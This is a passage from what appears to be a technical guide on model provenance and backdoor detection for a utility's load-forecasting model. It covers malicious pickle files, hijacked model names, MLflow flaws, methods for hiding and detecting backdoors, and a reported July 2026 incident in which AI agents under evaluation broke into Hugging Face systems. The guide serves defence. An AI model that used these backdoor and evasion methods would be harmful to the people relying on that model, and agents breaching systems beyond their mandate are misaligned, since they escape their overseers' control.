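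A two-of-three rule is a compromise between security and convenience. Assume that each key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, that each approver is away on 10% of days, and that all these events are independent.

| Approvals required | Chance that thieves hold enough keys | Chance that enough approvers are available |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 5.9% | 99.9% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 97.2% |
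| Three of three | 0.0008% | 72.9% |

Key thefts are rarely independent. If one administrator manages the three laptops that hold the keys, an attacker who breaks into that administrator's account might be able to steal every key. An attacker with one key can also try to trick a second approver with a request that looks routine, so each approver has to compare the digest with the test report before signing.

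### Model files that run code

Pickle, the Python format that some signing policies ban, shows why the registry needs a scanner. A pickle file consists of instructions for rebuilding a saved object. These instructions can call almost any function on the computer, including functions that delete files or send data elsewhere. The computer runs them while opening the file, before the model produces any forecasts.

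Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models exploiting this weakness on Hugging Face in early 2024. New ones were still appearing a year later despite added protections. Smith and Ingram attribute this partly to a lack of alternative formats and partly to developers who care more about a model's performance than its security.

Keras, a library for building neural networks, has a related problem. A developer can save a custom function, called a Lambda layer, in a model file, and loading the file can then run code. After version 2.12, Keras introduced a safe mode to prevent this, but newer versions still open files in the older format without this protection, so an attacker can supply a model in that format. Because updating the library doesn't solve this, the utility should have the registry reject old-format files.

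Safetensors is a safer format because it has no place for instructions. A file starts with a list of the model's arrays, giving each one's name, shape, number type and position, and the rest is plain numbers. A layer with 512 inputs and 96 outputs, at 8 bits per weight, takes up 49,152 bytes, which the loading program copies into memory.

A file of plain numbers can still be harmful. The security firm HiddenLayer found ways to exploit Safetensors to produce sabotaged models, according to Techzine. A Safetensors file also doesn't contain everything the model needs, so the feeder model still comes with preprocess.py, a program that an engineer should read line by line before approving it.

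The loading software can also have flaws. In July 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three vulnerabilities in diffusers, a library for models that generate images. They let a malicious model repository run code on any machine that loaded it, despite a safeguard against custom code. A feeder forecast wouldn't normally use diffusers, but the case is a good reason to load any new model on an isolated machine first.

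A scanner for pickle files reads the instructions without running them and looks for calls to dangerous functions. If it relies on a list of known dangerous functions, it can miss one that isn't listed. A stricter scanner permits only the few functions that the model needs and rejects everything else, but it will sometimes reject harmless files. Neither kind can detect a backdoor in the weights or a spread changed from 0.8 to 0.4, because both are stored as ordinary numbers. A clean scan is evidence that the file is safe to open, but the forecast still needs behavioural tests.

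### Abandoned model names

A model's full name on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. If a publisher deletes its account, somebody else may be able to register the same account name and upload a different model under the old full name. Any software that downloads the model by name would then receive the new owner's files. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this Model Namespace Reuse.

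The same can happen after a publisher transfers a model to another account. SC Media explains that this may attract less suspicion because there is little or no interruption before the hijacked version appears. When a model is deleted, downloads usually fail for a while, and somebody might investigate.

Unit 42 found abandoned models in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, and said thousands of open-source projects were also exposed. The researchers registered the name of a deleted account whose model Vertex AI still listed as verified. They uploaded a model containing their own code, and when Vertex AI deployed it, they gained access to the environment that hosted the model, according to SecurityWeek. They also demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's service.

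Palo Alto Networks reported the problem to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, and Google began scanning daily for models whose authors' accounts had been deleted. A daily scan could still leave a gap of several hours. Google's "verified" mark also falsely reassured buyers, since it stayed beside the name after the account was deleted.

The vendor in the example can protect itself with the information already in its provenance record. If its training job requests hub revision e03f5b71 and checks for digest 2fa98c60, a new owner's files will fail the check. The job will stop, but the vendor can continue from its saved copy of the base model.

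### Flaws in registry software

Even a carefully configured registry depends on software that may have security flaws. MLflow, an open-source program for tracking machine-learning experiments and storing models, had several in 2026. One let a logged-in user overwrite someone else's model files, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-2651*, an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities. According to the entry, the flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10, and attackers could use it to poison models or run code on computers that load them. It affected servers on which MLflow handled the file transfers. Write-once storage would have blocked the overwriting if the storage system, rather than MLflow, enforced the rule.

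Another flaw, which took no programming skill to exploit, was a default password in a settings file that came with MLflow. Anyone who knew the password and could reach the server could act as its administrator. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) shows that a researcher reported it in October 2025, four months before publication, and lists version 3.16.1 as the fix.

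According to OSV's *CVE-2026-2652* (2026), some functions in versions up to 3.9.0 worked without a login even when the administrator had required one. OSV's *CVE-2026-2734* (2026) reports that any logged-in user could list every version of every model, which would help an attacker choose an old version to bring back. OSV's *CVE-2026-2614* (2026) reports that an outsider could make a version's record point to a file of their choice on the server and then read that file.

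No single update fixed all of this. MLflow 3.10.0 stopped users from overwriting each other's files, but SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-69148* describes another missing permission check, for creating model versions, that remained until 3.15.0. Some flaws also stay secret for months. On 31 July 2025, a researcher reported one that let outsiders run code on an MLflow server, and the public learned of it on 13 February 2026, according to Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Artifact Handler Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). The utility should therefore keep its registry off the public internet and have the forecasting server check approval signatures itself, so that an intruder who controls the registry still needs two approval keys to change the model.

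### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems during what OpenAI (2026) describes as a security incident in one of its model evaluations. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they were inside from 11 to 13 July. They reached production computers, an internal database, service credentials and a small number of source-code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets, according to a later Hugging Face statement quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They also read some operational records of dataset searches.

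A utility's main concern would be whether the agents altered any hosted models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its own software packages were clean. The later statement also says no other customer-facing models were affected. Dubach notes, however, that the agents had gained write access to some systems. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it released, but the agents may still have been able to make one.

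Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. A publisher could also compare its hosted files with its own originals. The vendor in the example had downloaded its base model on 9 March, four months before the break-in, and recorded the digest. It could download revision e03f5b71 again and check that the digest was still 2fa98c60, which would show that the hub's copy hadn't changed since March. A user without an earlier digest would have to rely on the publisher's signature, if there was one, or ask the publisher for the correct digest.

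A change to the hosted base model in July did not threaten the forecast already running at the utility, because the operations manager had approved the finished bundle on 12 May. The change could have affected the vendor's next retraining if the vendor had downloaded the base model again without checking it.

### Choose where to download from

The utility can download models from a public hub, the vendor's registry or a private mirror, which is the utility's own store of approved copies.

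| | Private mirror | Vendor's registry | Public hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is available | The utility | The vendor | Anyone with an account |
| Main danger | Staff copy in a bad file or neglect updates | One break-in can reach every customer | Malicious uploads and reused names |
| If the internet connection fails | Downloads continue | Downloads stop | Downloads stop |
| If the supplier deletes a model | The utility keeps its copy | The utility may lose access | The utility may lose access |
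| Work for the utility | Storage, updates, backups and approvals | Checking each delivery | Checking each file and its publisher |

For the feeder forecast, it is probably best to receive new versions from the vendor's registry and copy them into a private mirror after approval. Operational computers should download only from the mirror. Staff can still use a public hub on computers not connected to the control network, either for experiments or to check the base model's digest.

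A mirror that copies everything from a hub each night gives little protection, because it will copy tampered models too. The mirror's own software also needs regular updates. Willison (2026) pointed out in July that the release notes for one version of Artifactory, a program that companies use to store and mirror software packages, listed eight vulnerabilities. A small utility that can't keep up with this work could pay a contractor to run the mirror, as long as its own staff keep the approval keys.

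## Keep the record intact when a model is converted or retrained

Each step that produces a new model file needs its own entry in the provenance record. In the feeder example, the training platform signed the full-precision weights, with digest 6be2d709, but the utility never runs that file. The vendor converted the weights to 8 bits, which produced a second file with digest 3d7b10fe. If the utility wants a copy for a small field controller, someone will have to compile the model for the controller's chip, creating a third file. Next spring the vendor will retrain the model on another winter of readings and produce a fourth.

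### What goes into a conversion

To quantise a model, a converter splits the weights into small blocks, picks a scale for each block, divides every weight by its block's scale and rounds the result to a whole number. With a scale of 0.005, a weight of 0.2371 becomes 47.42, which rounds to 47. When the model runs, it multiplies 47 by the scale and gets 0.235. The bytes are completely different after conversion, even though the forecast may hardly change.

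*What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, a study from October 2026, describes the conversion with a formula, here with words in place of most of its symbols:

Q = T(W, recipe, calibration data, other components; environment)

Q is the file that runs, and T is the conversion. The last column of the table gives invented entries for the feeder model.

| Input | What it is | Entry for the feeder model |
|---|---|---|
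| W | The full-precision weights | Digest 6be2d709 |
| Recipe | The number format for each part of the model | 8 bits throughout, except the last layer at 32 |
| Calibration data | Sample inputs, or statistics from them, that help the converter choose its scales | 56 days from all four seasons; digest d4713ac9 |
| Other components | Configuration and metadata that go into the finished file | Digests c0419e6a and 1af6d353 |
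| Environment | The converter's version, the compiler and its settings, the type of processor | Version 4.2, compiler settings file, x86 server |

Calibration data needs as much care as training data. If the vendor calibrates only with data from mild spring days, the converter may choose scales that suit those days and make the converted model less accurate on the coldest evening.

The environment matters because computers round differently. Many processors can calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. It gets 0.0088 if it rounds only at the end, but 0.01 if it first rounds 5.6088 to 5.61. Real processors keep more digits, but a tiny difference can still make the converter choose a different scale for a block, which changes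 the stored numbers.

The study converted the same language model on an arm64 Apple computer and an x86 Linux computer. Three of the four formats came out with different bytes on the two machines. The fourth, a simple 8-bit format that involves no search for the best scale, matched. When the researchers turned off the combined operation with a compiler setting, all four formats matched. The setting raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.06%, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

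### Unrecorded does not mean irreproducible

The researchers examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files, a common format for running language models on ordinary computers. They excluded two that contained no model weights. For each of the remaining 198, they checked whether an outsider could find every input, including the environment, needed to repeat the conversion of one representative file, and none passed.

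This result depends heavily on the environment requirement, because GGUF has no field for it. Nineteen model cards listed the converter's release, but none listed the compiler or processor type used for the conversion. The source weights and calibration data were available for as many as 148 repositories.

The researchers then tried to reproduce eight files anyway, a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each of four repositories by one publisher that discloses more than most. Using only what the model cards disclosed, they reproduced one. After they supplied two settings that the cards left out (the exact number format for each part of the model and the compiler's rounding behaviour), seven files matched bit for bit on x86 and five on arm64. The comparison covered the weights but not the metadata, where the converter may write the name of a folder on the publisher's computer.

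The eighth file came from an older release of the converter, which compiles to different code on different processors. The researchers tried six set-ups, and the best reproduced about half of the file's 339 weight arrays.

They also failed to recreate one publisher's calibration statistics, even with the same text and software release. The statistics typically differed by only about 0.005%, but that changed 141 of the model's 335 arrays. A vendor should therefore keep the calibration file it used and record the file's digest, because a description of how to recreate the file isn't enough.

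All of these files contain language models or other general-purpose AI models, not grid forecasters. The study also covered only one family of conversion software, running on CPUs, and a forecasting vendor may use a different converter. The figure of 0 out of 198 therefore doesn't estimate how many grid vendors could document their conversions, but it does suggest that a utility shouldn't expect this information unless it asks.

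### What a converter's signature leaves out

Suppose the vendor hires a contractor to quantise the weights. The contractor adds a backdoor, signs the 8-bit file and delivers it. The signature is valid and correctly identifies the contractor, but it doesn't show that the file is a faithful conversion of the weights with digest 6be2d709.

Sharif's draft standard goes further by having the converter sign a record containing the digests of the source model, the converted model and the conversion tool. The record also lists the rounding error in each layer, so a buyer can reject a model with unusually large errors. The draft has no field for calibration data or compiler settings, so someone using a different computer might be unable to repeat the conversion from the record.

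Checking that errors are small can also miss deliberate changes. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the study found that an attacker could make about two million small, scattered edits that its statistical check couldn't distinguish from ordinary differences between computers. A targeted attack needed far fewer edits. The researchers slightly changed the numbers that represent a single word, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried, and none of their statistical checks caught it.

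### Repeat the conversion

Re-derivation avoids having to decide how much error to allow. Someone independent of the converter reruns the conversion from the recorded inputs and compares digests. If honest conversions always produce identical bytes, changing even one weight causes a mismatch. Software engineers already do this with ordinary programs. In a recent version of Debian, a widely used Linux system, more than 96% of packages are identical when its developers rebuild them.

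The utility could repeat the conversion itself, since 200 million weights is a small job for a modern computer, or it could rely on an independent laboratory. The study proposes that several independent rebuilders publish signed results in a transparency log, so that each user doesn't have to repeat the conversion.

A match shows only that the conversion was faithful. If the full-precision weights already contained a backdoor, an honest converter would pass it on and the digests would still match. An attacker could also prepare a full-precision model that behaves normally until rounding brings out the hidden behaviour. Sharif cites a success rate of 88.7% for such attacks, but they may be harder to reproduce than that figure implies, since a preliminary run of one published attack in the quantisation study produced no working backdoor. The utility should still run its 30-day trial on the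 8-bit bundle, because a trial of the full-precision model could miss such an attack.

### Check random blocks of a large file

For a very large model, a buyer might repeat the conversion for only some blocks, chosen at random after the converter has committed to the finished file. If m of the N blocks are altered, the chance that k random checks find at least one is:

1 − (1 − m/N)^k

Suppose 0.1% of the blocks are altered and the buyer checks 3,000:

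1 − (1 − 0.001)^3,000 = 1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.95

If each block holds 256 weights, the feeder model has 781,250 blocks. Checking 3,000 of them covers less than 0.4% of the file but still gives a 95% chance of finding an altered block.

Like spot checks of training data, the method works badly against an attacker who changes very little. With 100 altered blocks, the same 3,000 checks would find at least one 32% of the time, and with a single altered block the chance falls to 0.4%. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a buyer would need about 810,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 altered blocks.

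The calculation also assumes that repeating the conversion of an untampered file gives identical bytes. In one 4-bit model from the study, changing only the compiler's rounding behaviour altered 0.22% of the weights. At that rate, 3,000 checks of an untampered file would find at least six or seven harmless mismatches on average, and the buyer couldn't tell them from tampering. For a model as small as the feeder forecast, repeating the whole conversion is simpler.

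### Let the hardware vouch for the conversion

Re-derivation requires the full-precision weights, which a vendor may not want to hand over. Hardware attestation is an alternative that uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the computer's owner can't inspect or tamper with. The hardware signs a statement of which program ran there and on what data.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes how this would work for quantisation. The protected area starts a known program and creates a fresh key pair. It then signs a statement of what it is running, which the vendor checks before encrypting the weights and sending them in. The program decrypts the weights, quantises them and computes the digests of both versions. It encrypts the quantised model, returns it to the vendor and publishes a signed statement that links the two digests. The utility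 can check that statement without seeing the full-precision weights.

| | Re-derivation | Attested conversion |
|---|---|---|
| What the checker needs | Every input, including the full-precision weights | The signed statement and the hardware maker's public key |
| Must honest conversions give identical bytes? | Yes | No |
| Whom the utility has to trust | Whoever repeats the conversion, possibly its own staff | The hardware maker and whoever approved the conversion program |
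| Main weakness | One missing setting can prevent a match | A flaw in the hardware can allow false statements |
| Can it clear a malicious source model? | No | No |

In tests by Schnabl and colleagues, running a language model in the protected area cost about 2.2 times as much as running it on an ordinary CPU. That figure is for answering test questions, but a vendor converts a model only once per release and could probably accept a similar increase. The hardware is a bigger worry than the cost. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) excludes from its security claims both physical attacks on such hardware and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing.

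An attacker may also swap the weights after the hardware has measured them (*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, 2026), so the utility still has to check the digest of the file it loads. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data and without special hardware, but they are still far too slow for most purposes. The same paper cites an overhead of 518 to 4,200 times the training time for logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model.

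A utility that can get the full-precision weights should prefer re-derivation, because its own staff can do the check. Attestation is the better choice when the vendor insists on secrecy or when the converter can't produce the same bytes twice.

### Infer a model's ancestry when records are missing

Suppose a hub announces that a popular base model contains a backdoor, and one of the utility's older vendors can't say which base model it used. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Statistical tests that compare the vendor's model with the backdoored one can sometimes show whether one was derived from the other.

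*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the fact that the units in a neural network's hidden layer have no natural order. Swapping two units, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. Training starts from random numbers, so unit 5 in one model has no reason to resemble unit 5 in a separately trained model. Fine-tuning usually leaves the units where they were. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then measures how well their positions agree. If the models are unrelated and the layer has 1,000 units, only about one pair will have matching positions by chance.

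In a comparison of 21 language models, which make 210 pairs, the test identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the test still matched it to its parent. The test also gives the exact probability that unrelated models would match so closely.

That version of the test requires two models with the same structure, and a dishonest vendor can defeat it by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues offer a second version that first realigns the units. It worked on shuffled models and on models with different structures, but it doesn't give an exact probability. Both versions count a distilled model, one trained to imitate another model's answers, as independent if it started from its own random numbers.

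modelDNA is a free tool that combines four comparisons of weights and needs to download only a small part of each file. It named the correct parent for all 13 models in its main test and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The test was small, however, and its score left out two difficult cases. One was a model whose maker had increased the number of layers from 32 to 48, for which the tool found no match. The other was in GPTQ, a compressed format that the tool can't fully read, although it still ranked the right parent first. It also can't reliably tell a 4-bit copy from a lightly fine-tuned model.

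Other methods have similar trouble with altered weights. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two fingerprints based on weights became clearly less similar after some fine-tuning, and that one of them was unstable after GPTQ quantisation. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports better results, with a family score between 0.999 and 1.000 after quantisation, pruning (removing some weights), merging and distillation. The distilled model in that test started from the base model's weights, so the result doesn't show that the method could recognise a copy trained from scratch.

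If the utility can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, it has less evidence of the model's origin. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, sent the same random prompts to pairs of models and counted how often both predicted the same next word. They inferred descent if a model agreed with the suspected parent significantly more often than with a set of control models. On benchmarks that included more than 600 models, using 3,000 prompts, they found 80–90% of the existing links, and 90–95% of the links they reported were real.

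Those figures depend on good controls. In the more varied benchmark, fewer than 10% of the reported links were real when the researchers cut the controls to four randomly chosen models. They also warn that heavy modification can hide a real link and that models trained separately for the same specialised task may look related.

That last problem would be serious for forecasting. Two good models of the same feeder will produce similar forecasts even if different people trained them, because both are predicting the same load. A test based on outputs would need controls trained for the same job, and probably some unusual inputs on which unrelated models disagree. Comparing weights looks more promising, because forecasting networks also have hidden units that can be reordered without changing the output. However, all of these studies used language models.

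If a test links the utility's model to the bad base model, the utility should stop relying on its model until it has checked whether the backdoor survived. If the test finds no link, the entry for the base model should remain "unknown".

### Decide when retraining needs a new record and approval

Retraining is harder to verify than quantisation. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* notes that random steps and hardware-specific optimisations make training difficult to reproduce exactly. The utility therefore has to rely mainly on records that the training platform generates.

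The same paper calls for new digests and signatures whenever somebody fine-tunes, quantises or prunes a model. Spoczynski and colleagues require an authenticated record of every such step, so that a checker can detect steps that are missing or out of order. Neither paper settles when the organisation running the model should approve it again. The utility could sensibly treat any change to the delivered bytes as a new version, with its own digest, record and approval. The amount of testing can depend on what changed.

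| Change | What to add to the record | Testing before approval |
|---|---|---|
| The same files go to another server | Nothing | Digest check only, no new approval |
| Same weights, converted again or compiled for another device | The new conversion and its inputs | Re-derivation if possible; comparison of old and new forecasts on a year of stored inputs |
| New configuration or preprocessing code | The changed files and who reviewed them | The same comparison, with an explanation of every large difference |
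| Another season of training data | New entries for data, training, conversion and evaluation | A full 30-day trial beside the current version |
| A different base model | A complete new record | The same checks as for a new purchase |
| Same files, but the forecast now controls a battery | The new permitted use | Tests of the forecast and battery software together |

The record for a retrained model should also identify the weights from which training started. If the vendor started from last year's weights, the new model may retain the effects of poisoned readings that the vendor has since deleted from the dataset. Starting from the base model avoids this, as long as the base model is sound.

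The vendor also needs a new test period, because training data that runs to February 2027 will include the April 2026 readings used to test the first version.

A 30-day trial limits the utility to about one retraining a month. If it wants to retrain weekly, it could keep a few weeks from each season out of the training data, test every new version on them, and run the new version beside the old one for several days. Two people would still have to approve each digest. Some models update their own weights every night, and under this rule each update would create a new version. The utility should turn off these updates unless it has staff to test and approve a new model every day.

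## Test a model whose history cannot be verified

Many vendors deliver a model's weights but not the data used to train them. For the feeder model, nobody already vouches for the data that trained its public base model. Suppose the vendor also added training data from other customers and won't let even an auditor see it. The utility then has to judge the model by testing the files it received and decide what to do if the tests leave doubts.

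### What an acceptance test establishes

An acceptance test runs the model on inputs with known answers and counts the failures. The utility must first define a failure, such as a day on which the load forecast is wrong by more than 1 megawatt for at least an hour. The arithmetic is the same as for random checks of a converted file, so a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 independent cases can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For other test sizes with no failures, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of cases.

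It is safer to count the 30-day trial as 30 cases than as 2,880, the number of quarter-hours it produces for each series. A feeder that is under cloud at 13:00 is probably still under cloud at 13:15, and all seven feeders share the same weather. With 30 cases, a perfect result only shows that the model fails on fewer than about 10% of days. Collecting 3,000 cases at one per day would take more than eight years.

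Testing on old readings can shorten the wait. A year of stored days without a failure would lower the limit to about 0.8%. However, this vendor won't reveal which days the model trained on, so the utility should use readings the vendor never had.

The calculation also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose a trigger requires three readings to each take one particular value out of 100. There are a million combinations, so 3,000 random tests would have about a 0.3% chance of including the right one. Tests on ordinary days might have no chance of including it, because an attacker can choose a combination that never occurs naturally. Passing every test is therefore almost no evidence that a model lacks a rare trigger, although a failure is a good reason to reject it.

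### Look for traces in the weights

Testers can also look for a backdoor directly. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe two main ways to do this. Their work is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoored models. The faster method, weight analysis, doesn't run the suspect model at all:

1. The tester collects models of the same design, some of them honest and some with backdoors that the tester planted.
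2. A program summarises each model's weights layer by layer, using figures such as the largest value, the average and the spread.
3. The tester trains a simple classifier to separate the honest models from the backdoored ones by these figures.
4. The program summarises the suspect model in the same way, and the classifier estimates the probability that it contains a backdoor.

This can work because a backdoor needs some units in the network to respond strongly to the trigger, which shifts their weights. The shifts have to be large in a small network, but a big network can spread them over so many weights that they can't be distinguished from ordinary variation, especially if its task is simple and leaves much of its capacity unused.

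Collecting the example models takes the most resources. In one experiment with small image classifiers, 20 examples were enough for good results, but the utility would have to train its own examples of a forecasting model with 200 million weights. It would also have to quantise them to 8 bits, because quantisation can hide the traces of a backdoor or produce similar ones. The utility could avoid that problem by getting the full-precision weights from the vendor.

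Two similar models can also look different because the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. Sorting each layer's weights by size before comparing them raised the AUC from 0.54, little better than chance, to 0.87 for one set of digit-reading networks. But sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for a set of road-sign networks fine-tuned from existing models, probably because their units were already in the same order. The feeder model was also fine-tuned, so a tester who has its base model should first try the comparison without sorting.

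### Search for the trigger

The slower method, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For a model that recognises road signs, it works roughly like this:

1. The tester takes some clean pictures of stop signs and picks a wrong answer that an attacker might want, such as "speed limit".
2. A program adds the same random pattern to every picture and measures how far the model is from giving the wrong answer.
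3. The program calculates which small changes to the pattern would bring the model closer, and makes them. A penalty on size keeps the pattern small.
4. After many repetitions, the program saves the pattern and starts again with another wrong answer.
5. The tester checks whether any wrong answer needed a much smaller pattern than the others, and tries that pattern on new pictures.

Making a clean model classify every stop sign as a speed-limit sign should require a large change to the images, but a sticker-sized patch may be enough if the model has a backdoor. If the search finds such a patch, the tester has a pattern to show the vendor, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability.

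The search can be slow because there are many wrong answers to try. For models that locate objects in pictures, several older search programs needed an average of 50 hours per model. A TrojAI team cut this to a few hundred seconds by focusing on the most promising candidates.

Each of a forecasting model's 96 outputs can take any value, so there is no fixed list of wrong answers to test. The utility would have to choose the errors that would hurt it most, such as a midday solar forecast 2 megawatts too high. The program could then search for the smallest change to recent readings that produces each error, within physical limits such as no solar output at night. Some change will always produce the error, because a forecast is supposed to depend on recent readings. To judge whether the change is suspiciously small, the utility would need to run the same search on a forecasting model it trusts.

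An attacker can also design a backdoor to evade the search. One TrojAI team trained backdoors so that the model's output changes less abruptly around the trigger, and the usual search methods failed to find it.

### How well detection worked in TrojAI

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency, started the TrojAI programme in 2020. Its premise was that a buyer receives a finished model from an outside developer and has to check it, as the utility does. The test team built 19,264 models, ranging from tiny malware detectors to language models with 9 billion parameters, and about half of them had backdoors.

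In each round, the test team published some models for the research teams to learn from and kept others secret. The research teams submitted their detectors as sealed programs, and NIST ran them on the secret models with no network access. This prevented anyone from improving a score by examining the secret models by hand.

The table shows the best AUC in each round from two weight-analysis methods and from trigger search. Reese and colleagues include some closely related methods under trigger search and list its results only for rounds in which it worked acceptably.

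| Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger search |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.99 in one round | 0.86 to 0.93 in five rounds |
| Locating objects in images | 0.96 and 0.75 | 0.96 and 0.93 |
| Language tasks, such as answering questions | 0.97 in one round | 0.92 to 0.95 in five rounds |
| Agents that navigate simulated worlds | 1.00 and 0.95 | 1.00 in both rounds |
| Detecting malware and hostile network traffic | 0.72 to 0.99 in three rounds | 0.99 and 0.71 |

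Two teams also scored a perfect 1.00 on large language models, but that test set contained only 12 models. The test team later tried the four best detectors on language models whose triggers worked less reliably. Some detectors still did well, but the worst did little better than guessing. A less reliable trigger could still be useful against a utility that runs its forecast every day, because an attacker who fails one day can try again the next.

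Even an AUC of 0.96 would leave a buyer with many false alarms, because backdoors are presumably much rarer on the market than in TrojAI's tests. A detector with roughly that AUC might catch 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 10% of clean ones. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models on sale have a backdoor. The detector would catch 9 of them but also flag 999 clean models, so a flagged model would have less than a 1% chance of containing a backdoor. The utility should treat a flag as a reason for more tests or questions to the vendor, not as proof of sabotage.

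### Detectors rarely transfer to new kinds of model

Detectors often did much worse outside the round they were built for. The test team ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two, and many failed to transfer. One team's later detectors did well on the earliest round and reasonably on the middle one, so experience with more kinds of model probably helped. Adapting detectors from image models to language models took substantial new work.

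Detectors were also very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. A vendor that withholds its training data may withhold these settings too, which would make it hard for the utility to build suitable example models.

No TrojAI round tested time-series forecasting. The nearest equivalent may be the backdoors that made an object-detection model misplace a box, since a box's position, like a forecast, is a set of numbers. But that model had to find objects in images, so the results can't be applied to a feeder forecast.

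Results for forecasting models are less encouraging. *TimeGuard* tested three existing detectors that inspect a model's inputs while it runs. On one dataset their AUC ranged from 0.36 to 0.56, which is close to guessing. The anomaly detectors in the GridTroj study did no better. Neither study measured how well weight analysis or trigger search works on forecasting models. A firm that sells either test to the utility should therefore first demonstrate it on forecasting models in which the utility has planted backdoors.

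### Weaknesses that nobody planted

TrojAI's detectors also raised false alarms on untampered models that had learned misleading shortcuts from their training data. If most pictures of cows show grass, for example, a model may partly recognise cows by the grass. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural Trojans" because someone who discovers one can use it much like a planted trigger.

A feeder forecasting model could learn a shortcut too. Suppose storms often interrupted the meter network, and the preprocessing code filled the gaps with zeros. The model might learn that a run of zeros means heavy cloud the next day. An ordinary communications fault in sunny weather would then lower the solar forecast, and an attacker could cause the same fault on purpose.

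One TrojAI team reduced false alarms by comparing a suspected trigger with the natural differences between two classes of image. If a pattern that makes the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs mostly resembles a real speed-limit sign, it is probably a natural feature rather than a planted trigger. This comparison improved the accuracy of one existing detector by 17 to 41%. TrojAI's test team made its clean models as accurate and as resistant to misleading inputs as it reasonably could. A commercial model may have been trained less carefully and could set off more false alarms.

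The distinction matters mainly when the utility decides whether to trust the vendor again. Either way, a small change in the inputs that causes a large, costly error is a fault that somebody has to fix before the model goes live.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

A sufficiently skilled attacker can evade detection altogether, according to a mathematical result by Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They consider a buyer who hires a dishonest developer to train a classifier, and prove two main results.

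One result shows that a developer can hide a backdoor in any model from a buyer who can only send it inputs and read its answers. The developer takes an untampered model and adds a check for a digital signature in the input. In a feeder forecast, the signature could be hidden in the last digits of the meter readings. The model gives the attacker's answer if the signature is valid and the original model's answer otherwise. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, so the buyer has no practical way to find an input that triggers the backdoor.

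The other result applies even if the buyer can examine the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain learning methods that first pass the inputs through a set of randomly chosen calculations and then learn how to combine the results. The dishonest developer uses the agreed data and method, and tampers only with the random choices. The buyer can't distinguish the tampered choices from honest ones in any reasonable time.

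Both proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. The proofs rule out a test that catches every backdoor, but they don't show that most backdoors are undetectable or that anyone has sold a model with an undetectable one. TrojAI's detectors found many of the simpler kinds of backdoor.

The result for buyers who can see the weights also doesn't cover a typical deep forecasting model, in which training adjusts every layer. The signature check is more general, but a buyer who can look inside the model may be able to see it. Reese and colleagues consider unusual additions to a model's structure relatively easy to find by comparing it with the published design. The utility should therefore ask for a model with a published structure and have an engineer compare the delivered model with it. This comparison won't catch every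 hidden check, because researchers have since found a way to write one into the weights.

Delivering a signature through a feeder's data would also be awkward. A common type of signature is 512 bits long. To fit it into one day of 96 readings, the attacker would need to control about six bits of each reading, which means being able to set it to any of 64 neighbouring values. If the readings are in steps of 1 kilowatt, that could change each one by up to 63 kilowatts, on a feeder that averages 3,200. Probably nobody would notice, but a single wrong bit would make the signature invalid.

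The utility could disrupt such a trigger by rounding every reading to the nearest 100 kilowatts before the vendor's software receives it. Rounding changes a reading by at most 50 kilowatts, compared with an average load-forecast error of 190 kilowatts, so it might not reduce accuracy much. An attacker who expected rounding could make larger changes or spread the signature over several days, but the tampering would then be more visible or take longer. Rounding would not stop a simple trigger, such as a large spike.

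### What poisoned data alone can't hide

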